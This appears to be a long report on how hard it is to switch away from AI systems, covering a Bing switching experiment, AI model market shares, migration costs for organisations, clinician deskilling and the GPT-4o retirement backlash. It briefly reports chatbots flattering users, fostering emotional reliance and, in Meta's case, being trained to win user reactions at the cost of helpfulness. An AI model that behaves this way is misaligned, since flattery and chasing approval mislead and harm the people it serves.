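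A company could learn more by varying when people receive a correction. To test a change that makes a chatbot less flattering, it could randomly assign new users to get the change after one week, three months or a year, and keep a comparison group on the old version throughout. At each date it would count how many more people complained or left than in the comparison group. If that number grew the longer people had used the chatbot, the chatbot would be getting harder to correct. Some of the growth could still occur because people who like flattery may be more likely to stay, so the company would also need to measure how much users liked flattery when they signed up. The test would leave some users with a known fault for a year, which is defensible only if the fault is irritating rather than dangerous.

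## Whether people switch when they can: defaults, usage data and data advantages

If past use ties people to a product, many of them should stay even when leaving is easy and a decent alternative is available. The most careful test of this is in web search, where users can switch search engines in a browser menu and lose little stored work. The evidence for AI models is rougher and comes mostly from records of what software developers buy.

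### Paying people to try Bing

For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues paid Americans to replace Google with Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They recruited desktop users from an online survey panel in spring 2024 and recorded their searches through a browser extension for about two months. Of the 1,461 people who stayed to the end, 96% had been using Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to groups.

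| What the researchers did | Bing's share of the group's searches in the final weeks |
|---|---|
| Nothing that concerned the choice of search engine | 1% |
| Asked people which search engine they wanted and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 22% |
| Offered money to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 40% |

Asking people to choose a search engine changed almost nothing, so the effort of finding the setting was not what kept them on Google. Trying Bing had a much larger effect. Among people offered $10 to use it for two weeks, 58% switched, and a third of those kept it when they chose again with no money at stake. When the researchers later asked people who had stayed with Bing why, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

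The people who accepted the money probably disliked Bing less than those who refused. Bing's share during the two paid weeks was 31% when the offer was $1 and only 74% when it was $25. Many Google users were therefore close to indifferent, while others strongly preferred Google.

### Preference, inattention and wrong guesses

More people stayed on Bing after using it for two days than after two weeks, at least partly because nobody asked the two-day group to choose again. Anyone in that group who wanted Google back had to remember to change the setting. Of those still on Bing at the end, 42% said they had forgotten or that changing back was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it.

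Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results to separate the reasons for staying. They estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their default, and that the effort of changing the setting is equivalent to less than a cent every two weeks. The median user of Google's Chrome browser would want to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after having tried it. This 21-cent drop is small, but it changes many people's choice because so many are nearly indifferent between the two search engines.

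With everyone attentive, well informed and free to switch without effort, Google's share of US desktop searches would fall from 89% to 76% in the model. Most of its share therefore reflects what people prefer. Inattention also protects whichever product happens to be the default, including the less popular one. Microsoft's Edge browser starts with Bing, and the model implies that making Edge users choose would be worth $42 a year to the average one, against 8 cents for a Chrome user. (Few Edge users took part, so the $42 is imprecise.)

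Transition cost is close to zero for search engines. Many people stayed with Google because they overestimated the forgone value, or what they would lose by leaving. This barrier disappears once they try the alternative. Search is an easy case, though, because a search engine holds no patient notes and switching requires no retraining. The near-zero transition cost for Bing is therefore weak evidence about the cost of replacing an assistant that an office has used for three years.

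### Few people left when the results got worse

For half of the people offered $10, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. This group clicked the top result 15 percentage points less often than the other half and rated Bing lower. After the two paid weeks, Bing's share was only about 3.4 points lower in this group. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

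Similarly, the court in the US case against Google cited internal experiments showing that Google could make its search noticeably worse without losing much revenue. In the simplest switching model, a supplier can neglect its product until customers start to leave. These results suggest that search can get noticeably worse before that happens, even though switching takes almost no effort. A company that relies on falling retention to reveal faults may therefore take a long time to find them.

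### The Google search case

In 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google was a monopolist and had behaved anticompetitively. Google was spending about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android phones. Allcott and colleagues used their model to simulate several remedies for the US desktop market, treating Google and Bing as the only competitors.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
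|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | $0 |
| Chrome asks new users to choose | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing becomes the default everywhere | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google gives Bing its search and click data | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

In the simulations, making Bing the default everywhere greatly harms users because some who strongly prefer Google never get around to switching back. Letting people try Bing and then asking them to choose moves slightly more searches to Bing than removing every obstacle to switching would, without making the average user worse off. The simulations leave out any response by Google, such as a change in how many ads it shows.

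In his September 2025 remedies decision, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, the Chrome browser or its Gemini AI app, but let it keep paying for default placement. He also ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. He did not order a sale of Chrome or require a choice screen. In December, he limited default contracts to one year.

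If the Bing results are right, dropping the choice screen did very little harm to competition. The ban on exclusive deals and the one-year limit could matter more, but only if some browser or phone maker uses them to show people another search engine, because people who never see the alternative will keep assuming it is worse.

### What Google's data would do for Bing

Whether data sharing helps depends on how much better a search engine gets as it records more searches. Allcott and colleagues used Bing's logs to follow 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in the previous year. They measured how often people clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. They used only the improvement that came from Bing putting a different result on top, to avoid counting changes in who was searching.

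More data helped, but each further doubling of the number of searches added only a roughly constant amount. With Google's data, people would click Bing's top result 24.8% of the time instead of 23.5%. Reversing Bing's results had lowered that rate by 15 points and Bing's market share by about 3.4. If the response is proportional, a rise of 1.3 points would gain Bing about

3.4 × 1.3 / 15.3 ≈ 0.3

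percentage points, and only among people who had already tried it. Even at the upper limit of 9 points for the reversal, the gain would be under one point.

Data is worth more to a newcomer than to Bing, which already has a lot. By the same estimates, increasing the recorded searches for a term from one to 5,000 raises the click rate by about 6 points. The calculation also covers only queries and clicks, whereas the court's order includes part of Google's index of the web. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the experiment because they have to extrapolate from new search terms to common ones.

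### Why developers pay more for closed AI models

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of AI models through a single connection. Some of these models are closed, meaning only the companies that made them and their partners can run them. Others are open, so anyone can download them, and many firms compete to sell access. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

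Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected daily figures from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for 79% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, although open models scored about 90% as high on a standard test of scientific reasoning and cost far less.

How much less is not entirely clear. Nagle and Yue write that closed models cost six times as much as open ones, but also give average prices of $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, which is a factor of eight. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, repeats both figures. The first comes from weekly comparisons over the whole period and the second from an average for the summer, and the paper doesn't reconcile them. Both count only the text that developers send to a model. The revenue shares also include the text that the model writes, and they imply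 that a closed token earned

(95.8 / 79.3) ÷ (4.2 / 20.7) ≈ 6

times as much as an open one. Six is therefore the safer figure, though it rests on list prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which looks at money actually spent, sets a 48% share of tokens for open models against 15% of the dollars. That makes a closed token a little over five times as expensive.

Some of this premium buys better work. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that developers use much more capable models for programming than for translation. The newsletter Interconnects argues that coding agents are the first large market in which customers keep paying heavily for better models. But test scores can't account for the whole premium. In summer 2025 the open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth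 of the price, but developers used GPT-4.1 far more. Tests may miss qualities that matter in daily use, such as how often a model makes things up.

Developers may also be paying for a supplier that stays online and that they can hold to a contract. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and within days had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Reliability and accountability are forgone value, since a new customer would want them too.

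Integration is the only one of these explanations that involves a transition cost. Nagle told Eastwood that companies build a whole set of tools around a closed model and would find it costly to switch in the short run. Nobody has measured how much of the premium this explains. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving to better and cheaper open models would save customers about $25 billion a year, but they leave out the cost of switching. They also point out that some of those customers could save by moving to a newer closed model. Distrust of open models can't explain why those customers haven't moved. They may not have noticed the newer model, or they may have tuned their instructions to the old one.

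*State of AI* (2026) finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use across models on OpenRouter. This weak link may reflect quality rather than lock-in, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Demirer and colleagues compared companies selling the *same* model and found that a 10% lower price was associated with slightly more than 10% extra use. So developers do shop around when only the price differs. To separate lock-in from quality, a researcher could compare the models new customers choose with those long-standing customers use for the same tasks. If both groups pay the same premium, past use isn't the reason for it.

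### Shifts between AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Leading AI models lose their position quickly. Demirer and colleagues report that the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its tokens, and that none existed in February. Anthropic held half the market early in the year, Google passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took a large share from both after August.

Some of this turnover involves no change of supplier. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, the model drew its users mainly from the previous Sonnet and hardly affected other companies' models. Developers who buy access this way seem quite ready to accept a supplier's replacement for its own model. That is encouraging for corrections that a supplier makes itself, but less so for a customer or regulator who wants a different supplier.

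Taboga's estimates for 2026 show a much larger shift away from the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The column for all other models is the difference between his totals.

| Week beginning | Closed models of the four US developers (trillion tokens) | All other models (trillion tokens) | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
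| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The investor Tunguz likewise put open models at 69% of tokens in June 2026. The 80% share that closed models held in 2025 did not reflect lasting lock-in, at least in this marketplace.

But use of the four companies' closed models nearly tripled in the six months when their share fell from 62% to 23%, while use of everything else grew almost sixteenfold. Their share could have fallen that far even if every existing customer stayed and new work went elsewhere. Some firms did leave. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Token counts also exaggerate the shift in spending, because tokens from open models are so cheap.

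The shares are approximate. Demirer and colleagues put open models at 45% of tokens in August 2025, whereas Nagle and Yue, also using OpenRouter data, never put them above about 30%. OpenRouter handles roughly 1% of the market, and its customers are disproportionately startups and people who want to be able to switch. Companies that run open models on their own computers don't appear in its figures.

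Using several models would make it easier for a firm to leave one of them, because it could gradually shift work to another it already knows. In records from Microsoft's cloud service, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single model, which looks more like trying out other models than keeping a working substitute. Microsoft's catalogue at the time also consisted largely of OpenAI's models, so a firm could use several models and still depend on one supplier.

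All of this concerns businesses that buy access by the token. It isn't direct evidence about people whose personal assistants hold years of conversations, and the churn on OpenRouter doesn't show that such people are equally free to switch.

### How far user data protects an AI developer

No experiment on AI models has produced an estimate comparable to the one for Bing. The indirect evidence suggests that user data gives the leading companies a fairly weak advantage over competitors. On the scientific reasoning test, Nagle and Yue found that an open model took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed one in early 2024, and 13 weeks in early 2025. The makers of open models caught up without the leading companies' customer conversations.

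They may have obtained part of the benefit by training on the answers of closed models, which is called distillation. Taboga reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. If distillation works well, a rival can copy what a developer learned from its users without seeing those users' data.

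Taboga doubts that it works equally well for every kind of task. A copy learns what the original does when things go right, but gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Suppose it strays from the original's path with a probability of 1% at each step. The chance that it strays at least once is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

in a task of ten steps, but 63% in a task of a hundred. Developers can also hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful part to copy. Taboga concludes that it is too early to say how long the data advantage will last.

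User data may also help a product keep users more than it improves the product. When Meta trained its assistant on users' heart reactions, the assistant received more hearts but scored lower on helpfulness. A rival without those reactions might have a less popular but more useful assistant. A developer could measure the value of its own data by training two versions of a model, one with its users' conversations and one without, and testing both on people who have used neither.

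## What an organisation must rebuild to replace an AI system

A developer on OpenRouter can send the next request to a different model by changing one line of code. An organisation that has built an application around one model can change the same line, but the application may work badly because engineers fitted many other parts to the old model. Rebuilding those parts accounts for much of the transition cost. The supplier may have done nothing to create that cost, since the organisation's own staff built most of the parts to make the application work better.

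### Layers that resist transfer

Engineers give a model standing instructions, called prompts, and revise them whenever it misbehaves. After a year, a prompt may contain dozens of phrases added only to correct one particular model's behaviour. Another model may respond to the same text differently. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester imagines a pricing agent that lowers a price after a change of model and sells 10,000 items before anyone expects it. The harness, which is the code that feeds the model its instructions and controls which tools it can call, causes similar trouble. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, thinks the harness affects results more than the choice among today's best models (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). Box now tests models and harnesses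 in combination.

Some companies also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside one model, and those adjustments are useless in a model with different numbers. The company can reuse its examples to train the new model, but it needs specialists to do that and must check the result again. PayPal decided to fine-tune less partly because each new model meant starting over.

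Many assistants also search a company's documents by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The assistant turns the user's question into a list too, then fetches the passages whose lists are closest. This works only if the question and passage lists are compatible. Suppose each list has just two numbers, and one supplier's model puts invoices near (1, 0) and holiday requests near (0, 1), while another supplier's model does the reverse. If the company switches to the second model for questions but keeps the passage lists made by the first, a question about invoices will fetch holiday requests.

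The company therefore has to run all its documents through the new model. If it kept the originals, this mostly takes computing time. The labels attached to each passage can be harder to recover. Playtech's *Captivitatea într-un ecosistem AI*, a Romanian article on the cost of changing AI suppliers, warns that a platform may not export the link between a passage and its original page. The company could then be unable to show which document an answer came from.

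An AI agent, which carries out tasks in several steps, needs connections to other software such as the accounting system or the customer database. The security company Snyk scanned 3,044 business environments and found that counting such components made the average company's AI footprint about three times larger than its list of models alone. Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger* (2026) adds that nearly half of the companies had no declared models in their own code, because they used AI through other firms' services and packages. Such a company may have to wait for someone else to replace the system.

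Open standards let a new model use the same connections, but the rules for using them may not carry over. Playtech describes a firm in which small invoices follow one route, mismatched orders go to a particular colleague and new suppliers get an extra check. Staff adjusted many of these rules after minor incidents they have since forgotten. If the rules exist only in the supplier's visual editor, the firm has to reconstruct decisions that its staff no longer think of as software.

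Agents can also keep a memory of past actions and the lessons drawn from them. A supplier might export this memory as text, but another system may not store or retrieve it in the same way, and notes that helped one model can mislead another. The consultancy BCG warns that companies can end up making decisions inside an architecture they don't wholly own and can't change. BCG doubts that contracts can do much about this, since they would have to define concepts such as interpretation and judgement.

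The organisation must also give each new system access to some data and block it from the rest. In a survey by the networking company NetFoundry (2026), 54% of organisations said even routine firewall changes take a week or more. This delay is small compared with the others, and some of it is useful caution.

A good set of tests makes a switch easier. The software company 6sense checks each new agent in seven areas, and Kimberly Bloomston, its chief product and technology officer, told IT Brew that these tests remove much of the guesswork from changing models. But she counts evaluation history among the hardest things to transfer. Past results describe the old model, so they can't show how often the new one will fail in rare cases. Also, if engineers recorded the old assistant's answers as the correct ones, a replacement that fixes one of its mistakes will fail the test.

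In regulated industries, someone must also show that the replacement complies with the rules. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, points to European rules for finance, critical infrastructure and medical devices, which established suppliers have spent years learning to satisfy. A hospital that finds a better product may still have to wait for the product to be certified. A first-time buyer would have to wait too, so transition cost includes only the checks that the hospital must repeat because it already runs another system.

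Finally, the organisation must rebuild staff routines. People who trust an assistant read fewer emails in full and wait for problem cases to appear in a list. Playtech notes that even if every connection passes its tests on the day of the move, someone still has to show colleagues where the waiting cases are, how to correct an error and what happens to approvals that began in the old system.

### How long a move takes to pay for itself

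Playtech's hypothetical firm pays €6,000 a month for its AI platform and has an offer of €4,000 for a comparable one. The move would take 400 hours of staff time at €60 an hour, which is €24,000. The firm would also spend €8,000 on running both platforms for two months. The time needed to recover these costs is

(€24,000 + €8,000) ÷ (€6,000 − €4,000 per month) = 16 months.

A firm buying its first platform would have to do the set-up work with either supplier, so it could simply take the cheaper offer.

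The result is sensitive to small changes. Playtech itself adds €6,000 for rebuilding the index, testing and training. The last two rows below are further variations on the 16-month case.

| Assumption | Months to recover the cost |
|---|---|
| Labour and parallel running only | 16 |
| A further €6,000 for the index, testing and training | 19 |
| Staff spend ten extra hours a month checking the new system | 23 |
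| One chance in five that the firm has to go back, with nothing saved | 20 (on average) |

New models arrive every few months, so a better one may appear long before an organisation recovers the cost of switching. A manager who expects this may reasonably wait, and then face the same choice later with more built on the old platform.

This firm wants to move to save money. If moving also removed a fault that cost it €2,000 a month, the benefit would double and the payback time would fall from 16 months to eight. But if the fault cost the firm's customers that €2,000 instead, and led to no complaints or fines, the firm would still calculate a payback time of 16 months. A government can also order an organisation to remove a system, as the Pentagon did with Claude, whether or not the move pays for itself.

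### What organizations report about real moves

In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% of them said their company had replaced the model in a live system in the previous year while keeping the application around it. Of this group, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% called it almost effortless. The new model did at least as well as the old one in 55% of cases. In the other 45%, either performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the original model.

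These answers describe swaps that companies attempted, which makes them more useful than forecasts. They probably understate the difficulty of the average swap, since companies that expected the most trouble may never have tried. But the question covered any change of model, so some of the delays may have occurred when companies moved to a newer model from the same supplier, which can also be disruptive.

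In Stacklok's October 2026 survey of 520 technical leaders, about 57% expected a full migration to take four months or more, and over 80% said they had delayed, scaled back or restructured one. Only 8% used a single model provider. Stacklok sells software for companies that use several models, and its *How to thrive in a multi-model world* (2026) tells potential customers that switching is never cheap inside a "walled garden". All the survey answers are self-reported, and the four-month figure is what respondents expected, not a measured duration.

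The 80% figure relates most closely to the last step of the four-step argument, in which corrections come late or weakened, but it doesn't establish that dependence caused the delays. Ordinary software projects also run late, and a team that restructures a migration may just have found a safer order for the work. It would be more useful to know what share of the delayed migrations were supposed to fix a known fault, and what happened to users in the meantime.

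Executives in another survey were much more confident. Pipeline reports that 89% believed they could switch AI suppliers within four weeks. Two-thirds had attempted a migration, and 58% of those said it had failed outright or taken significantly more effort than they expected. The difference from Stacklok's respondents may come from the wording, or from asking executives instead of the people who would do the work. Zapier sponsored the survey and advertises its software as a way to reduce reliance on one AI supplier, so it too gains if readers worry about lock-in.

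Many organizations don't know what they would have to rebuild. IBM surveyed 1,000 senior executives in early 2026, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. Of these, 91% said they did not fully understand their dependencies on AI suppliers, models and infrastructure, and 71% thought switching their main supplier or model would be difficult. IBM sells AI systems and consulting, but the 91% figure is plausible given how many components Snyk found outside the lists of models.

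As with the firms in Microsoft's cloud records, using several models doesn't guarantee a working substitute. Most enterprise customers of Okta, which manages logins for businesses, used more than one AI platform in June 2026, according to its usage data. In IBM's survey, 73% described their AI as deliberately multi-vendor, yet 69% said this was partly because separate business units made their own decisions. For example, the sales team may use one model and the legal team another.

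### Whether staff can still do the work without AI

An organisation can rebuild every technical layer and still be unable to replace an AI system if its staff have lost the skills to work without AI. It would need those skills most if it had to switch the system off before a replacement was ready.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examinations,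 although the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 105.

The comparison was not randomized, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and a changing mix of patients as possible explanations for the effect. The effect remained after statistical adjustment for some patient characteristics.

A later Norwegian trial more closely resembled a correction, because it took the AI away (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, always in the same order. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

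| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations while doing others without it. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once the AI is gone.

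The trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI had not improved their rate, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from the AI, but they also gained practice during the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Several did very few examinations in the last phase.

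Other studies are fairly reassuring. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced the technology, though growing experience could again have masked a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI later performed better by some measures, but it studied only six doctors. Together, these results suggest that skill loss in colonoscopy is a real possibility, with better evidence for a dip during AI use than for lasting damage.

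Studies like these follow people who already had a skill and still use it some of the time. An organisation can also lose a skill when it does not replace experienced staff who leave, as with the dental practice's receptionist. Testing the remaining staff would not detect this loss if they never did that job.

In 2025 the evaluation group METR ran a randomized trial in which software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time. Afterwards the developers estimated that the tools had made them about 20% faster (Schieferdecker, 2026, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*). In 2026 METR had trouble recruiting developers willing to work without AI.

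Developers' reluctance to work without AI is weak evidence that they have lost skill. The tools had improved, and a developer who could still write everything by hand might refuse to, just as an accountant might refuse to give up spreadsheets. These developers may mostly want to avoid losing the tools' benefits. But their reluctance suggests that staff would object if an employer withdrew a coding tool. It also makes dependence harder to measure, because the developers who rely on AI most are probably the first to decline a trial that takes it away.

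### Using AI to move away from AI

AI may also make these migrations much cheaper. Coding agents can rewrite connections, convert data and adjust prompts until the new model passes the old tests. In the payback example, if agents did half of the 400 hours of work at negligible cost, the payback time would fall from 16 months to 10. If they did all of it, the firm would only need to recover the €8,000 cost of parallel running, which would take four months.

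AI Central's *A Systemic Shift* reports that 32% of organizations in McKinsey's 2026 survey had declined at least one software purchase because coding agents could build the functions in-house. McKinsey did not ask whether any of them had finished building the replacement. Declining a new purchase is also easier than removing a system that people already use.

Klotz makes a conceptual argument that companies which build their own software with AI are still locked in, but more loosely. They own the code and the business rules inside it, so they no longer depend on an application's supplier. They still depend on the provider of the AI model that writes and maintains the code, but several providers offer similar models and the code can move between them. Klotz expects suppliers of finished software to respond by adding AI features that make their products harder to leave.

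Klotz, writing in May 2026, also identifies work that coding agents did poorly at the time, such as migrating old systems with undocumented links and rules that exist only in people's habits. Better agents may be able to infer many of those rules from records of past decisions. But an agent that copies the old system's behaviour from its records will also copy its faults unless someone tells it which decisions were wrong. Even a perfect agent can't shorten a regulator's review by itself or give staff practice with the new system. Coding agents were widely available when the VentureBeat survey took place. Most swaps still took weeks, though they might have taken longer without agents.

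Schieferdecker is less optimistic than Klotz about the new kind of dependence. She uses the term "software production lock-in" for an organization that has fitted its development knowledge, tests and workflows to one AI model or platform. Such an organization may own all its code and still be unable to change it efficiently without the supplier. Most companies also doubt that they could quickly leave their main cloud provider (Hale, 2026, *Most companies don't think they could leave their main cloud provider quickly*).

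Klotz's argument is stronger when one company wants to leave than when many have to leave together. In Snyk's scan, the top four providers accounted for about 71% of the models it could identify. If a serious fault forced one of those providers to withdraw a model, its customers would all need engineers and computing capacity from the remaining suppliers at the same time. Some would also lose the coding agent they had planned to use for the move, because it ran on the withdrawn model.

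## Withdrawals of AI models and companions that users were attached to

When a developer retires a model, much of the disruption falls on people who, unlike an organisation that changes its AI supplier, had no say in the decision. They may try to stop the retirement. The best-documented attempt was over GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

### Removed and restored within days

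On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the new default and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the presenters of the launch broadcast asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Some people had lost a working routine, while others felt they had lost a companion. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Altman said OpenAI would bring the model back. He wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models they depended on for work had been a mistake.

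OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, and Altman did not promise to keep it. He said the company would watch how much people used the model before deciding how long to offer it, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese account of the campaign to save the model.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work and other uses to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. Needing time to switch is a transition cost, while losing a preferred style is mostly forgone value, since a newcomer might like that style just as much.

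OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as a better model rather than as a fix for problems with GPT-4o. But later in August it said that GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. By restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI gave paying users a model that it considered worse in this respect. It had already withdrawn the model's April update because it flattered users.

### Rerouting sensitive conversations

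OpenAI soon restricted the restored model. On 2 September it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month users noticed that other models were answering their emotional messages. On 27 September Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a chat.

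A new petition demanded that OpenAI stop passing off another model as GPT-4o. Turley defended the switching as a safety measure, and OpenAI kept this narrower correction, within two months of yielding to users over GPT-4o's removal. The switching applied to the conversations in which a flattering model could do the most harm, and users could keep GPT-4o for everything else. But people who valued it mainly as a confidant lost much of what they had won in August.

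### Retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It also said its newer models offered a better personality, more support for creative work and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

Safety was also a reason, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. People briefed on the decision said OpenAI officials had struggled to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. By then several families had sued the company over the chatbot. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" had publicly called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned, meaning its behaviour did not match human interests well enough, and expressed hope that it would die soon.

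When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A petition started before the model was first removed passed 20,000 signatures. Some users in China, who reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks, threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and others reportedly wrote to OpenAI's investors Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*.

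This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It removed the model on the announced date, except from custom chatbots built by business and education customers, where it remained available until 3 April. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. TechRadar's *OpenAI a tourné la page GPT-4o* reports that supporters marked the model's second birthday in May with a video in Times Square.

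By October the petition had 23,930 signatures, but the campaign's demands had shrunk. Supporters first asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Then they asked it to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it. In July a coalition also asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights. ITHome reports that OpenAI has not responded.

Software developers have kept access to GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, where OpenAI plans to shut down the last general-purpose versions on 14 January 2027. The newest of these dates from November 2024. Many campaigners miss a later version, which ChatGPT used. OpenAI withdrew the matching developer version, "chatgpt-4o-latest", four days after the February retirement.

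### What the 0.1% figure means

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. One in a thousand of them would be 700,000 people, which is consistent with the Journal's report of possibly hundreds of thousands.

The share is only 0.1% partly because most users could not choose GPT-4o. OpenAI offered it only to people who paid at least $20 a month, and these subscribers had to select it in a submenu for every new chat. If 5% of users had such a subscription (an assumed figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. A daily count also misses people who did not use the model that day. If people who liked GPT-4o typically chose it on two days a week, about 3.5 times as many people would have used it each week as on an average day.

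Some subscribers may have preferred GPT-4o but never looked for it, since people often stay with a default out of inattention, as they did in the search experiment by Allcott and colleagues. Rerouting had also made GPT-4o less attractive for emotional conversations. OpenAI's own decisions therefore helped produce the low usage figure that it then gave as a reason to retire the model.

Even so, the figure shows that few people still used GPT-4o regularly, which limited what OpenAI could lose by retiring it. If all 700,000 had cancelled a $20 subscription, OpenAI would have lost about $14 million a month. In August, by contrast, it had removed a model that was the default for everybody.

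The figure does not measure how much each remaining user lost. The people who still selected GPT-4o every day after six months were probably among the most attached, so the average loss per person may have been larger in February than in August.

### Who protested and what they said

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is based on 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, posted on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read the posts and found that about 13% expressed reliance on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% expressed attachment to it. Some posts expressed both, and about two-thirds expressed neither.

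The percentages are shares of posts rather than of people, and the average account contributed almost four posts. Anyone who used the hashtag was likely to want GPT-4o back, so the sample leaves out users who didn't mind the change or welcomed it. People may also exaggerate grief or anger for an audience. The study therefore can't show what share of ChatGPT's users were dependent on GPT-4o.

Lai also found that 16 of the 31 posts (52%) that described the loss of choice with words such as "forced" or "imposed" mentioned users' rights or consent, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Language about friendship or grief was no more common in those 31 posts than in the rest. The way OpenAI removed the model may have caused some of the anger, separately from any attachment, though 31 posts are too few to be sure.

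Wu studied a longer period of the campaign, collecting 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted them into categories. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Each post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
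|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised support and a history of working together | 11% |

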